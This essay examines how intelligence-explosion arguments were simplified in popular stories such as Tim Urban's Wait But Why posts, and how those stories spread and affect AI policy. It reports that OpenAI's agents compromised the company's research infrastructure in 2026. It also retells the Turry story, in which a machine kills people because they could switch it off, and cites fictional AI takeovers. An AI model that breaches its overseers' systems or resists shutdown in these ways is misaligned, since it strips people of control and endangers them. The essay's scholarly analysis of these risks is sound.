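# How popular stories of an intelligence explosion shape public attitudes and AI policy

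## The intelligence explosion argument and how a story can affect policy

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the ability of artificial intelligence (AI) driven by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same job even better. A statistician set out the idea in a few sentences in 1965, and philosophers and computer scientists have argued over it since. But most people who have heard of it first met it in a runaway story, a popular account in which AI passes human level and then escapes human control or understanding. Examples include Tim Urban's 2015 blog essay on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) and the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*.

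People who work on safety governance disagree about these stories. Safety governance covers the rules and institutions that aim to reduce severe harm from AI, such as testing before release, incident reporting and international agreements. Some think the stories alerted the public to the risks, while others think they made a practical problem sound like science fiction. Readers need to know something about the original argument to judge between these views, because otherwise they can't tell what a story added or left out.

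### Good's argument and its heirs

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. His 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", contains an argument that fits into four steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
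3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows almost by definition from steps 1 and 2. Step 4 is the problem, because "better" doesn't specify how much better or how soon. If each new machine adds half as much improvement as the previous one, the improvements go on forever but their total never exceeds twice the first gain. Good had to assume that the gains would not shrink like this, and he gave no reason why they wouldn't.

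Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. As Gizmodo pointed out in an article on Good, people who quote the passage usually drop this condition, along with his statement that human survival depended on building such a machine early. Without those two parts, his hopeful, conditional argument reads like a prophecy. Good had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that the explosion would lead to either utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

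The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its popular name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a talk for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he predicted "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought laws against it were futile because each advance in automation gives such a large advantage that a ban only ensures somebody else gets there first. He acknowledged that he had only analogies for what would follow, chiefly the rise of humans over other animals.

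The inventor Ray Kurzweil relied more on trend lines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extrapolated the exponential growth of computing power and expected human-level machines by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. He expected people to merge with their machines along the way.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists his three cases: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A legislature would have time to respond to a slow takeoff but not to a fast one. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

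### A growth rate that nobody has settled

Bostrom put the question into one relation:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, whether from researchers, money or the system's own work. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. Improving human minds through diet and public health, for example, has rising recalcitrance, because each further gain takes more effort than the last.

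AI is unusual in this picture because the system can supply its own optimization power. Bostrom calls the point where it supplies most of that power the crossover. Many technologies contribute to their own development without getting close to that point. *Superintelligence 6* gives a hypothetical example in which Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its time, so the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast, a gain too small for anyone to notice.

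The relation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing without assumptions about how optimization power (O) and recalcitrance (R) change as the system gets smarter. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) assumed that optimization power grows linearly with intelligence and compared two cases. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises linearly with intelligence, growth approaches a steady pace and there is no explosion. He argued that recalcitrance could easily rise this way if a system makes the easy improvements first and must search harder for each later one.

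A single number can stand for this whole dispute. Suppose the system does all its own improving, so that O equals I, and let recalcitrance vary as I to the power (1 − a). The relation becomes dI/dt = I^a. When a is 1, recalcitrance is constant. When a is below 1, improvement gets harder as the system gets smarter, and when a is above 1 it gets easier. Starting from I = 1, the solutions are (1 + t/2)² for a = 0.5, e^t for a = 1, and 1/(1 − t/2)² for a = 1.5:

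| Time t | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the last entry means that the curve steepens until something outside the equation stops it, such as a shortage of chips or electricity. A low value of *a* gives people more time but doesn't guarantee safety. With *a* = 0.5, the system still reaches about 2,600 times its starting level by *t* = 100.

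Early data would reveal little about which value of a is correct. At t = 1, a system with a = 1 stands at 2.7 and one with a = 1.1 stands at 2.9, and the noise in any real measure of AI ability would hide that difference. At t = 10, the first system has reached about 22,000 and the second has become infinite. Two careful people could therefore look at the same early data and tell opposite stories about what comes next.

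Benthall tried to settle the matter for one ability, prediction. A system can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only until it reaches the limit of its hardware. After that, it needs new hardware or data from outside. This is a good argument against an isolated program that rewrites itself, but it has much less force against a company that buys more chips every quarter. Benthall himself called the argument indecisive. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, of the research group Epoch AI, judge that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments would help most.

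### What laboratories measured in 2026

In 2026 the companies began publishing figures on how much AI contributes to their own AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in its research organization. Until June, the agents' total had been below the human total. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably lag behind such metrics because the tasks AI does worst become the bottleneck.

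OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), a follow-up published in November, estimated how often agents finish research tasks without human help. From March to October, the share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI said humans remain central to the work, as Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

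Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *When AI builds itself*, published in June, that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development and that only evidence from inside AI companies can. As evidence, it reported that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per day as in 2024 and that Claude wrote more than 80% of it. The Decoder noted that the actual productivity gain was unclear and that, by Anthropic's account, no AI could yet design its own successor entirely unaided.

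More code also meant more code to check, and human review became Anthropic's bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an everyday example of recalcitrance and a textbook case of Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the slowest remaining part sets the pace. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instant, the project finishes twice as fast, but further progress in writing code won't make it any faster.

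The head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* in an interview published on November 29 that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the quality and rapid release of the laboratory's Gemini 4 models. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, counted four of these models released in five weeks, and noted that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the self-improvement loop runs by itself. An interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, and frequent releases do not necessarily mean that the models' abilities are growing faster.

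There is less evidence from outside the companies. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies from 2026 in which agents tackled unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Two cases are a small sample, but they test research whose answers can't be checked automatically, which benchmarks mostly leave out. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5, so that later ratings can show a trend.

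Together, these figures show optimization power from AI rising fast inside at least two companies. They provide much less evidence about recalcitrance, so they leave the value of a open. As of late 2026, it is wrong to call recursive self-improvement pure fantasy, because AI now does a good deal of the work of building AI. But no measurements show that the explosion has started.

### From argument to narrative

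An argument draws a conclusion from premises, and a critic can challenge a single premise. A narrative presents events in order, usually with a main character and an ending, and readers tend to judge it as a whole by whether it feels plausible. Benthall presents Bostrom's case in both forms, first as separate propositions and then as what he calls "a compelling narrative", in which a project builds a machine that can modify itself, the machine improves itself in pursuit of its goal, its intelligence explodes, and it decides the fate of humanity.

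Benthall's narrative leaves out qualifications that appear in the propositions. In the propositions, recalcitrance is *likely to be lower for machines than for humans*, and rapid growth follows *if* it is low enough. The narrative treats low recalcitrance and the resulting explosion as given. Benthall, a sceptic who was trying to be fair to Bostrom, dropped these qualifications within a single paragraph, and a blogger with a deadline and a large audience has far more reason to do so.

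The Singularity Institute, a research group devoted to making an intelligence explosion go well, was an early critic of relying on stories. It wrote that it was interested in "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling", and dismissed robot rebellions as science fiction. But stories also have legitimate uses. Writing out events month by month can expose a gap in an argument that is hard to see in a list of premises. Stories can also reach people who will never read such a list, which is most people.

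The story form matters for policy because each teller adds a lesson, and the lessons differ even though the mechanism is much the same. Good wanted the machine built early, and Vinge thought legislation useless. Benthall wanted attention to move to rules on data access and storage. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he hoped AI companies would slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

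### How a story could change policy

Several things have to happen before a story about an intelligence explosion changes what a government does. A writer simplifies the argument, and the simple version spreads. Some of the people who encounter it come to believe it, and some of those support a policy because of it. The issue then has to become salient, meaning that people consider it important compared with other issues, whichever side they take. Finally, the government has to act.

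A story can fail to affect policy at any step between being read and changing a vote. A reader may believe it and conclude, as Vinge did, that laws are pointless. A voter may tell a pollster that AI needs strict rules and then choose a candidate based on housing prices. Suppose 1,000 people read a story, half believe it, half of those come to support mandatory testing, and one in ten of those supporters cares enough to vote on it. The story has then produced 25 votes. But a story can also affect policy with little change in public opinion, because one reader who advises a minister may have more influence than the other 999.

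News events also make a story's influence harder to measure. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security. Anyone who began to worry about AI that summer may have been reacting to the news without having encountered a story about runaway AI. A rise in worry after a popular essay is therefore poor evidence that the essay caused it. An experiment that shows the essay to a random half of its participants provides much better evidence, though only about the early steps from story to policy.

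Whether a story helps or hurts depends on which outcomes one counts, and five are concrete enough to check. One is accuracy of belief. Since nobody knows the value of a, a reader who becomes certain that an explosion will happen, or that it cannot, has learned something false. Another is level of concern, which surveys can measure directly. More concern is not always better, because worry can lead to despair as well as action.

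Whether reading the story makes people more willing to support specific measures, such as testing before release or a duty to report incidents, is a better test of its effect than whether they support "regulation", since people can endorse regulation without agreeing on any particular measure. The political weight of that support can be seen in votes, donations, letters to representatives and the subjects that candidates choose to raise.

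The last outcome is the content of the resulting policy, for which the text of a law matters more than the speeches around it. A government that takes the explosion seriously might require safety tests, but it might equally fund an effort to reach superintelligence before a rival does. A story that produced the second result would have hurt safety governance, no matter how many people it had alarmed. A story can also improve policy while leaving legislators misinformed, since they could pass a sound testing law with a garbled idea of recursive self-improvement.

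## How the argument was simplified into tiers and a runaway machine

Tim Urban published the first half of *The AI Revolution* (2015) on his blog, Wait But Why, on 22 January 2015 and the second half later that month. By May, Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), judged in *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015) that the two posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since Kurzweil's book. He agreed with most of what Urban wrote, which makes his long list of corrections more useful than a hostile review would be.

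Urban took his growth curves from Kurzweil, most of his account of the danger from Bostrom, and a few formulations from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk. Part 1, which Gizmodo Australia republished, runs from the history of technology to the intelligence explosion. Part 2, published on Wait But Why in 2015, discusses when superintelligence might arrive and what the outcome might be. Urban names his sources, so readers can check how he used them.

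### Progress that only speeds up

Urban opens Part 1 by imagining a man from 1750 transported to 2015, where the shock might kill him. To shock someone else that badly, the man would have to bring a person from about 12,000 BC to 1750, and that person would have to go back more than 100,000 years to find someone he could shock as much. Urban explains these shrinking intervals with Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns, which holds that more advanced societies advance faster because they are more advanced. Kurzweil expected the 21st century to bring 1,000 times the progress of the 20th.

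Nobody has a unit for measuring progress, so whether the claim holds depends on which technology one picks. Muehlhauser thought it might be true of information technology and false of energy and transport, and he cited several writers who argue that innovation in general has slowed. Urban kept one of Kurzweil's qualifications, that each technology follows an S-curve of slow growth, a spurt and then a levelling off. But he used it only to explain away the quiet years from 2008 to 2015, and suggested that a new spurt might be coming. Used this way, the law fits any evidence, because even slow progress can be taken as a sign that the next spurt is due.

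Urban's hardware forecast mistakenly uses two different growth rates. He writes that $1,000 bought a millionth of a brain's computing power in 2005 and a thousandth in 2015, and would buy a whole brain's worth by 2025. That thousandfold rise per decade requires doubling every year. But he also cites Moore's Law as a doubling every two years, which gives a 32-fold rise per decade and puts the same milestone around 2035. Muehlhauser's objection, by contrast, implies that sufficient hardware could arrive sooner. He wrote that an AI might need far less computing power than a brain, because its design could be as different from a brain as a plane is from a bird.

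Part 2 has only one sentence on diminishing returns, the doubt that matters most for an intelligence explosion. Urban writes that doubters might argue each advance in intelligence is exponentially harder than the last, which would cancel out the exponential growth. He then adds "And so on" and moves to the next camp, so a reader could easily miss the whole dispute over recalcitrance.

### Three calibres of machine

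Urban then sorts AI into three "calibres". Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) specializes in one area, such as chess or spam filtering. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) can perform any intellectual task a human can. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) ranges from slightly smarter than people to trillions of times smarter.

Bostrom defined the top tier, but the term for the middle tier, AGI, is older. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), traces it to Mark Gubrud, who used it in 1997 for systems that could replace human intelligence in essentially any phase of operations. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. The definition in that book also required "autonomous self-control". Urban's version keeps the breadth but drops the autonomy, even though his story is about a machine that escapes.

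Urban also links the tiers, writing that each new narrow system adds a brick to the road to AGI and ASI. Muehlhauser replied that most narrow methods probably contribute nothing to general AI, because many past methods did well at first and then hit a dead end. Urban had reported that scientists could now emulate the 302-neuron brain of a worm, and suggested that an ant's brain might follow and then a mouse's. Muehlhauser wrote "No we haven't" in response to the claim about the worm.

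### The staircase and the jump past Einstein

Part 2 puts intelligence on a staircase, with animals on the lower steps, humans further up and more steps above them. Urban uses the steps to show differences in the quality of thinking rather than its speed. A chimp whose brain ran thousands of times faster still couldn't build a model from a plan, and a machine two steps above humans would be as far beyond them as humans are beyond chimps. The machine might take years to climb one step near chimp level, but only hours once it is two steps above humans. At ten steps above humans, it might be climbing four steps every second.

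Urban admits in a footnote that the animals' positions are not based on numerical data. Without a scale, the speeds at which machines climb the steps mean nothing. Anybody could redraw the upper steps twice as tall and halve the rate of climb, and no fact about brains or computers would favour one drawing over the other. The picture correctly shows that human intelligence is not a natural ceiling, but it also makes it look as if machines will therefore leave the human level quickly.

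Urban argues that a machine climbing through the animal range of intelligence will cross the human range almost at once, going from Bostrom's "village idiot" to beyond Einstein. He reasons that the gap between the dullest and the cleverest human, which looks huge to people, is tiny on a scale that includes other animals. But a small gap on this scale could still take a long time to cross. The step from a weak mathematician to a great one could be small on a scale that starts with mice and still require most of the work.

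The machine then starts improving itself. Urban writes in Part 1 that once it reaches Einstein's level, "it has an easier time" and makes bigger leaps. He assumes, without argument, that the machine gets smarter faster than the problems get harder. In Part 2, he quotes a line from Yudkowsky that has the same effect, saying that no problem is hard in itself, only hard for a certain level of intelligence.

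In Urban's most dramatic passage, a machine reaches the level of a four-year-old, produces the unified theory of physics within an hour, and 90 minutes later is "170,000 times more intelligent than a human". Urban presents this as a possibility, but he doesn't explain where 170,000 comes from or what it counts. The IQ of 12,952 that he mentions next is meaningless, since an IQ score only places a person relative to other people. Muehlhauser objected that a lot of knowledge comes from interacting with the world, where even a one-second experiment is slow for a computer. Physics is a good example, because a theory needs measurements and the instruments can take years to build.

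Urban also overstated Bostrom's position. He reports that Bostrom considers a fast takeoff the most likely kind, but Bostrom concluded that a fast *or moderate* takeoff looked likely, and a moderate one can last years.

### What the experts had told the surveyors

Urban cited a survey to show that serious people believed all this. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would exist, how soon superintelligence would follow and what HLMI would mean for humanity. They released a short version of the results in 2014 and reported the survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016).

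| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% | 6% |
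| 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 75% | 18% |

Of the 170 people who replied, 115 came from conferences that the surveyors had organized or hosted. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, refused to answer because he thought the questionnaire was biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed some of the people who hadn't replied but got only three more answers, and found no sign that this group expected later dates. Urban used the combined results, in which the AGI conferences count most. Muehlhauser advised using the answers from the most-cited researchers instead.

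The survey had no question about the date of superintelligence, so Urban estimated one. The pooled medians were 10% within two years and 75% within 30, so he guessed that the 50% mark lay at 20 years and added that to 2040 to get 2060. He called this a ballpark figure. Later in the same post, however, he presents "ASI by 2060" as the view of the survey's median respondent, and near the end he writes that "the median expert put that moment at 2060". He adds that Kurzweil's date of 2045 is not much more ambitious. The most-cited researchers gave a median of 50% at 30 years, so the calculation for them needs no guess and gives 2080, which is 35 years after Kurzweil's date. Adding medians is a rough method in either case.

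Müller and Bostrom's survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning machines able to practise most professions at least as well as a typical person. They avoided "human-level", which they found elusive and likely to put people off, and "artificial general intelligence", which would have tied the survey to one camp. In another footnote, Urban expands HLMI as "Human-Level Machine Intelligence" and tells readers that it is what he calls AGI. This turned answers about most professions into answers about every intellectual task, which is a higher bar.

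The survey also gives little support to the essay's plot, in which a machine leaves people behind within hours. The pooled median estimate for any takeoff within two years, which would include this one, was 10%, and the most-cited researchers put it at 5%. To his credit, Urban printed the 10% in Part 2, but the takeoff is fast in the stories he tells in both parts. Experts were more receptive to the general argument than to that timetable. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median researcher thought one version of that argument about as likely to be right as wrong.

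### Immortality or extinction

In Part 2, Urban pictures species wobbling along a balance beam. He thinks ASI will probably knock humanity off it, into extinction on one side or immortality on the other. He took the idea of these two end states from Bostrom and most of the details of immortality from Kurzweil, including tiny robots that repair cells and reverse ageing. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil still making such predictions in 2024, when he told an audience that after 2029 a diligent person would gain more than a year of life for each year that passed.

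The unhappy ending is the story of Turry, a machine that a small company builds to produce handwritten marketing notes. Its goal is to write as many notes as it can and to keep getting better at writing them. The engineers connect it to the internet for an hour, and a month later it kills everyone. Within a year it has covered the Earth in stacks of notes. Urban stresses that Turry is not evil and never changes its goal. It kills people because they could switch it off and it can use their atoms. This fairly summarizes Bostrom's view that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. Muehlhauser, tired of explaining to AI scientists that nobody serious was worried about evil robots, thanked Urban for the summary.

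But the two endings leave out the outcomes in between. Urban reported that the survey's respondents gave a 52% chance to a good or extremely good outcome, 31% to a bad or extremely bad one and 17% to a neutral one, and he concluded that experts were pretty sure AI would be a huge deal. The full breakdown is much milder, with 24% for "extremely good", 18% for existential catastrophe and the other 58% for outcomes that were neutral or on balance good or bad. The most-cited researchers gave these intermediate outcomes 72%. Urban did point out that the question was about human-level AI, and he expected fewer neutral answers to a question about superintelligence.

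He also writes that no one can know what ASI will do, and that anyone who pretends to know doesn't understand the idea. That is hard to reconcile with a forecast of immortality or extinction.

At least one simplification made the picture less frightening. Muehlhauser wrote that many people in the camp Urban called "Anxious Avenue" were 65% to 85% confident that superintelligence would lead to human extinction, which is far gloomier than Urban's description of them.

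Urban placed over three-quarters of experts in two camps, the worried "Anxious Avenue" and the optimistic "Confident Corner". The camps disagree about how superintelligence will turn out, but both assume it will be enormously powerful. A decade later, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found a different division among 111 AI experts. One cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only about 10% of the people contacted replied, so the sizes of the clusters are uncertain. Still, people who expect AI to remain a tool have no obvious place in either of Urban's camps.

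### Where a system from 2026 would go

The tiers seemed clear in 2015 because every AI system was plainly narrow. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but agents still failed at most of OpenAI's model-serving jobs and at both unpublished research questions that researchers gave them.

These systems don't fit neatly into any of Urban's tiers. They aren't narrow, since they write software and run experiments as well as proving theorems. They aren't AGI in Urban's sense, because people can do intellectual tasks that these systems can't. But in parts of mathematics they have surpassed the best humans, which is supposed to happen last in Urban's sequence.

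The gaps between AI and human abilities may close, but at different times. Burnell and colleagues call current abilities "jagged" and propose replacing the single level with a profile of ten faculties, including reasoning, learning, attention and social cognition. For each faculty, testers would measure what percentage of a representative sample of adults the system outperforms. Suppose a system passes the median adult in reasoning six years before it does so in learning. By the time it reaches human level "across the board", its reasoning will have had six more years to improve. On this view, AI never merely equals people, because the first AGI would already be far ahead of them in many ways. Urban partly recognized this when he listed a computer's advantages in speed and memory.

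Whether a machine counts as human-level also depends on which humans it is compared with. One of the experts Müller and Bostrom surveyed couldn't say what a "typical human" is. Burnell and colleagues would test adults with at least a secondary education, while Field defined AGI as AI that is better at science than the best human scientists. A machine could meet the first standard and fall far short of the second. Its score would also depend on the tools it could use, much as a person's arithmetic depends on having a calculator.

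Even a clear win over people can give a misleading picture of a program's ability. *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?* (2019) describes a program that played the video game Breakout at a "human level" until researchers changed the brightness of the screen. Its performance then collapsed, though human players hardly notice such a change. The paper calls "human level" a meaningless standard unless the test requires learning from few examples and coping with unfamiliar conditions.

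Recursive self-improvement could begin before a machine has general intelligence. The machine must be good at AI research, but it could be very bad at other tasks, such as reading faces. Urban describes a computer with two main skills, doing AI research and rewriting its own code, but he presents it as a way to reach AGI. A safety rule that took effect only when a company announced AGI could therefore come too late.

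### Other scales and the companies' vocabulary

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, from 2023, measures performance separately from generality. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the thresholds. A "Competent" general system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" system the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a narrow Virtuoso system. General systems of about 2024 rated only "Emerging", below all of these levels.

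This grid can describe a machine that is brilliant at one thing and mediocre at most others. But it still treats a system as either narrow or general, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel complained. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the five degrees of breadth they proposed instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more political problem that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of benchmarks, so those decisions stay with a laboratory that builds the systems it grades.

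OpenAI's internal scale ranks AI by the kind of work it can do, from Chatbots at level 1 to Organizations at level 5. According to *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), a level 5 system could still be a tool with no persistent identity. A system at the top of OpenAI's scale therefore doesn't have to resemble Turry. But the scale still puts the levels in a single order, and an AI with uneven abilities can fit several of them at once.

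Companies often prefer the popular vocabulary in their names and plans. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, and Meta named its AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs. Both use the word for what they are trying to build. Sam Altman had used a similar phrase as a warning. In 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

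In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, Import AI, that an AI able to develop its own successor could arrive within two years and set off recursive self-improvement. He compared it to a 3D printer that prints itself a finer print head with no outside technology. The comparison leaves out the chips, electricity and experiments that an AI company has to get from outside.

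### The case for the simple version

Urban's admirers had good reasons. In a short notice for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, Guan (2015) called the series "a perfect primer for the layperson". Y Combinator (2018) credited Urban's posts on AI and two other subjects with millions of reads. Few of those readers would have worked through Bostrom's chapter on takeoff speeds. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, has recorded an audio version of the first part. Urban also gave readers a long reading list that included critics such as Paul Allen and Gary Marcus.

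The core of the essay has held up well. A machine can be dangerous without malice, and its abilities need not stop at human level. One rebuttal has held up less well than the essay itself. Muehlhauser wrote in 2015 that almost nobody was working on recursive self-improvement, because it was too far beyond what AI could do. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing figures on how much of their research AI does.

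A better complaint is about which parts other writers passed on. In *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, Kottke (2015) recommended the essay to his blog's readers and picked out the jump to Einstein and the passage about 170,000 times human intelligence, which have the least evidence behind them. Smithsonian Magazine told the same story without Urban's "could", saying that AI "will likely" catch up with people and then "blow past" them within days or even hours. Its writer may not have read Urban, but "likely" implies a much higher probability than the 5% that the most-cited researchers gave for a takeoff within two years.

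Versions like that were also easy for sceptics to attack. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers a talk in which the web developer Maciej Cegłowski argued that such extreme-sounding claims deserve extra suspicion. Urban could have weakened that criticism without losing his story or many of his readers. After writing that the smarter machine has an easier time, he could have added one sentence saying that the next improvement might be harder to find.

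## How the stories spread from blogs to mass audiences

Smithsonian Magazine dropped the "could" from Urban's story, a change that didn't require anyone to lie. Researchers who studied nuclear accidents and toxic waste had described the process decades earlier. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) wrote *The Social Amplification of Risk* to explain why events that experts rate as minor sometimes cause an uproar, while hazards proven to kill, such as smoking and indoor radon, get little attention.

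### How a warning changes as people pass it on

Their model comes from communications theory. A source sends out a signal, and a series of "stations" relays it. A station can be a scientist, a government agency, a newspaper, a campaign group or a friend. Each station takes in only part of what reaches it, interprets that part, and sends on a new message that suits its audience. It can strengthen some elements, weaken or drop others, and add its own. Kasperson and colleagues suspected that adding or removing symbols was the most powerful change.

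The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows how public reaction can amplify a risk. The accident released radioactivity that was judged unlikely to kill anyone, but reports then spread that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor within two days. People generalized from the accident to nuclear power as a whole, opposition grew, and regulators tightened the rules. Operators around the world began shutting down and restarting their reactors more often for safety checks. Shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation, so the reaction may have increased the risk.

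The framework uses "ripples" to mean effects that spread beyond the people first involved. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first, but then people around the world cut their consumption of the cheese by more than a quarter, regardless of who made it.

The authors called the framework "fledgling" and did not claim that it could predict which risks would be amplified. A follow-up, *Social amplification of risk*, examined 128 hazard events and found that social processes substantially shaped their economic and social impact, and that this effect varied systematically with the type of risk.

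The framework is harder to apply to an intelligence explosion than to Three Mile Island. Engineers could estimate the deaths from that accident, which provided a baseline for judging the public reaction. Experts have no agreed estimate of the danger from runaway AI, so nobody can show that the public worries too much or too little about it. But anyone can check whether the message people receive matches the original.

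Jagiello and Hills (2018) ran that check as an experiment in *Bad News Has Wings*. They arranged 154 people in 14 chains. The first person in each chain read four articles that balanced the good and bad points of either nuclear power or food additives, then wrote a message for the next person. Each person wrote a new message for the one after them, up to the eighth. Messages about nuclear power grew more negative along the chain. In the food-additive chains, any such trend was too weak to distinguish from chance.

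At the sixth position each chain split in two, and the sixth person in one branch also read the original articles. This cut the share of distorted statements to 20%, compared with 61% in the other branch, but did not make the messages significantly less negative. A correction can therefore reduce factual errors without changing the tone. The participants were mostly in their early twenties. The study is decent evidence that messages about a dreaded subject become more negative as people retell them, but weak evidence that this happens faster than with a dull subject, because the difference in trend between the two topics was not statistically significant.

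### The plots that fiction supplied

Most people have seen a machine escape human control in a film, though almost no one has direct experience of it. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", ends with the robots wiping out humanity. I. J. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a ship's computer kills most of its crew. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence network becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war.

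Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI, looked at some 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for a 2019 paper and sorted the themes into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope for immortality but fear losing their humanity, and hope for a life of ease but fear becoming obsolete. They also hope for gratification but fear alienation from one another, and hope AI will give them dominance but fear it will rise up against them. The runaway story belongs to the last pair. Good's condition that the machine be docile separates that hope from that fear, and storytellers may drop the condition because a docile machine gives them no conflict to build toward.

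*Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) draws on interviews with 25 scholars in 2020 about the dominant stories about AI. The scholars described the positive stories as over-optimistic or close to magic, and the negative ones as either about threats to a person's own job and safety or "existentially spectacular". They thought accounts of AI in everyday life were scarce because such accounts attract less attention and advertising. These findings are the scholars' impressions, and the researchers did not count the stories themselves.

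Images from fiction accompany even articles that reject the story. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour dismissed insiders' talk of extinction as a claim that their own work is supremely important and deserves huge investment. The magazine ran the piece under a still of Arnold Schwarzenegger in *Terminator 2*.

### From Bostrom to the statements of 2023

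Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which includes a chapter on how quickly an intelligence explosion could happen, made a *New York Times* bestseller list in 2014. Elon Musk was its most effective promoter. In August 2014 he recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bostrom's argument has many steps and qualifications, but Musk reduced it to a comparison with nuclear weapons, which people already feared.

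Urban's essay followed in January 2015. Ryan, a reader who posted it to the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that the first half already had 22,000 shares when the second appeared, and guessed that it had hundreds of thousands of views. One person who replied to his post had thought superintelligence unlikely but probably fatal if it came. After this person read the essay, superintelligence seemed "quite likely to happen", and even the happy endings looked like an awful way to organize society. Urban had wanted to convey both the likelihood and the hope, but only the likelihood came across to this reader.

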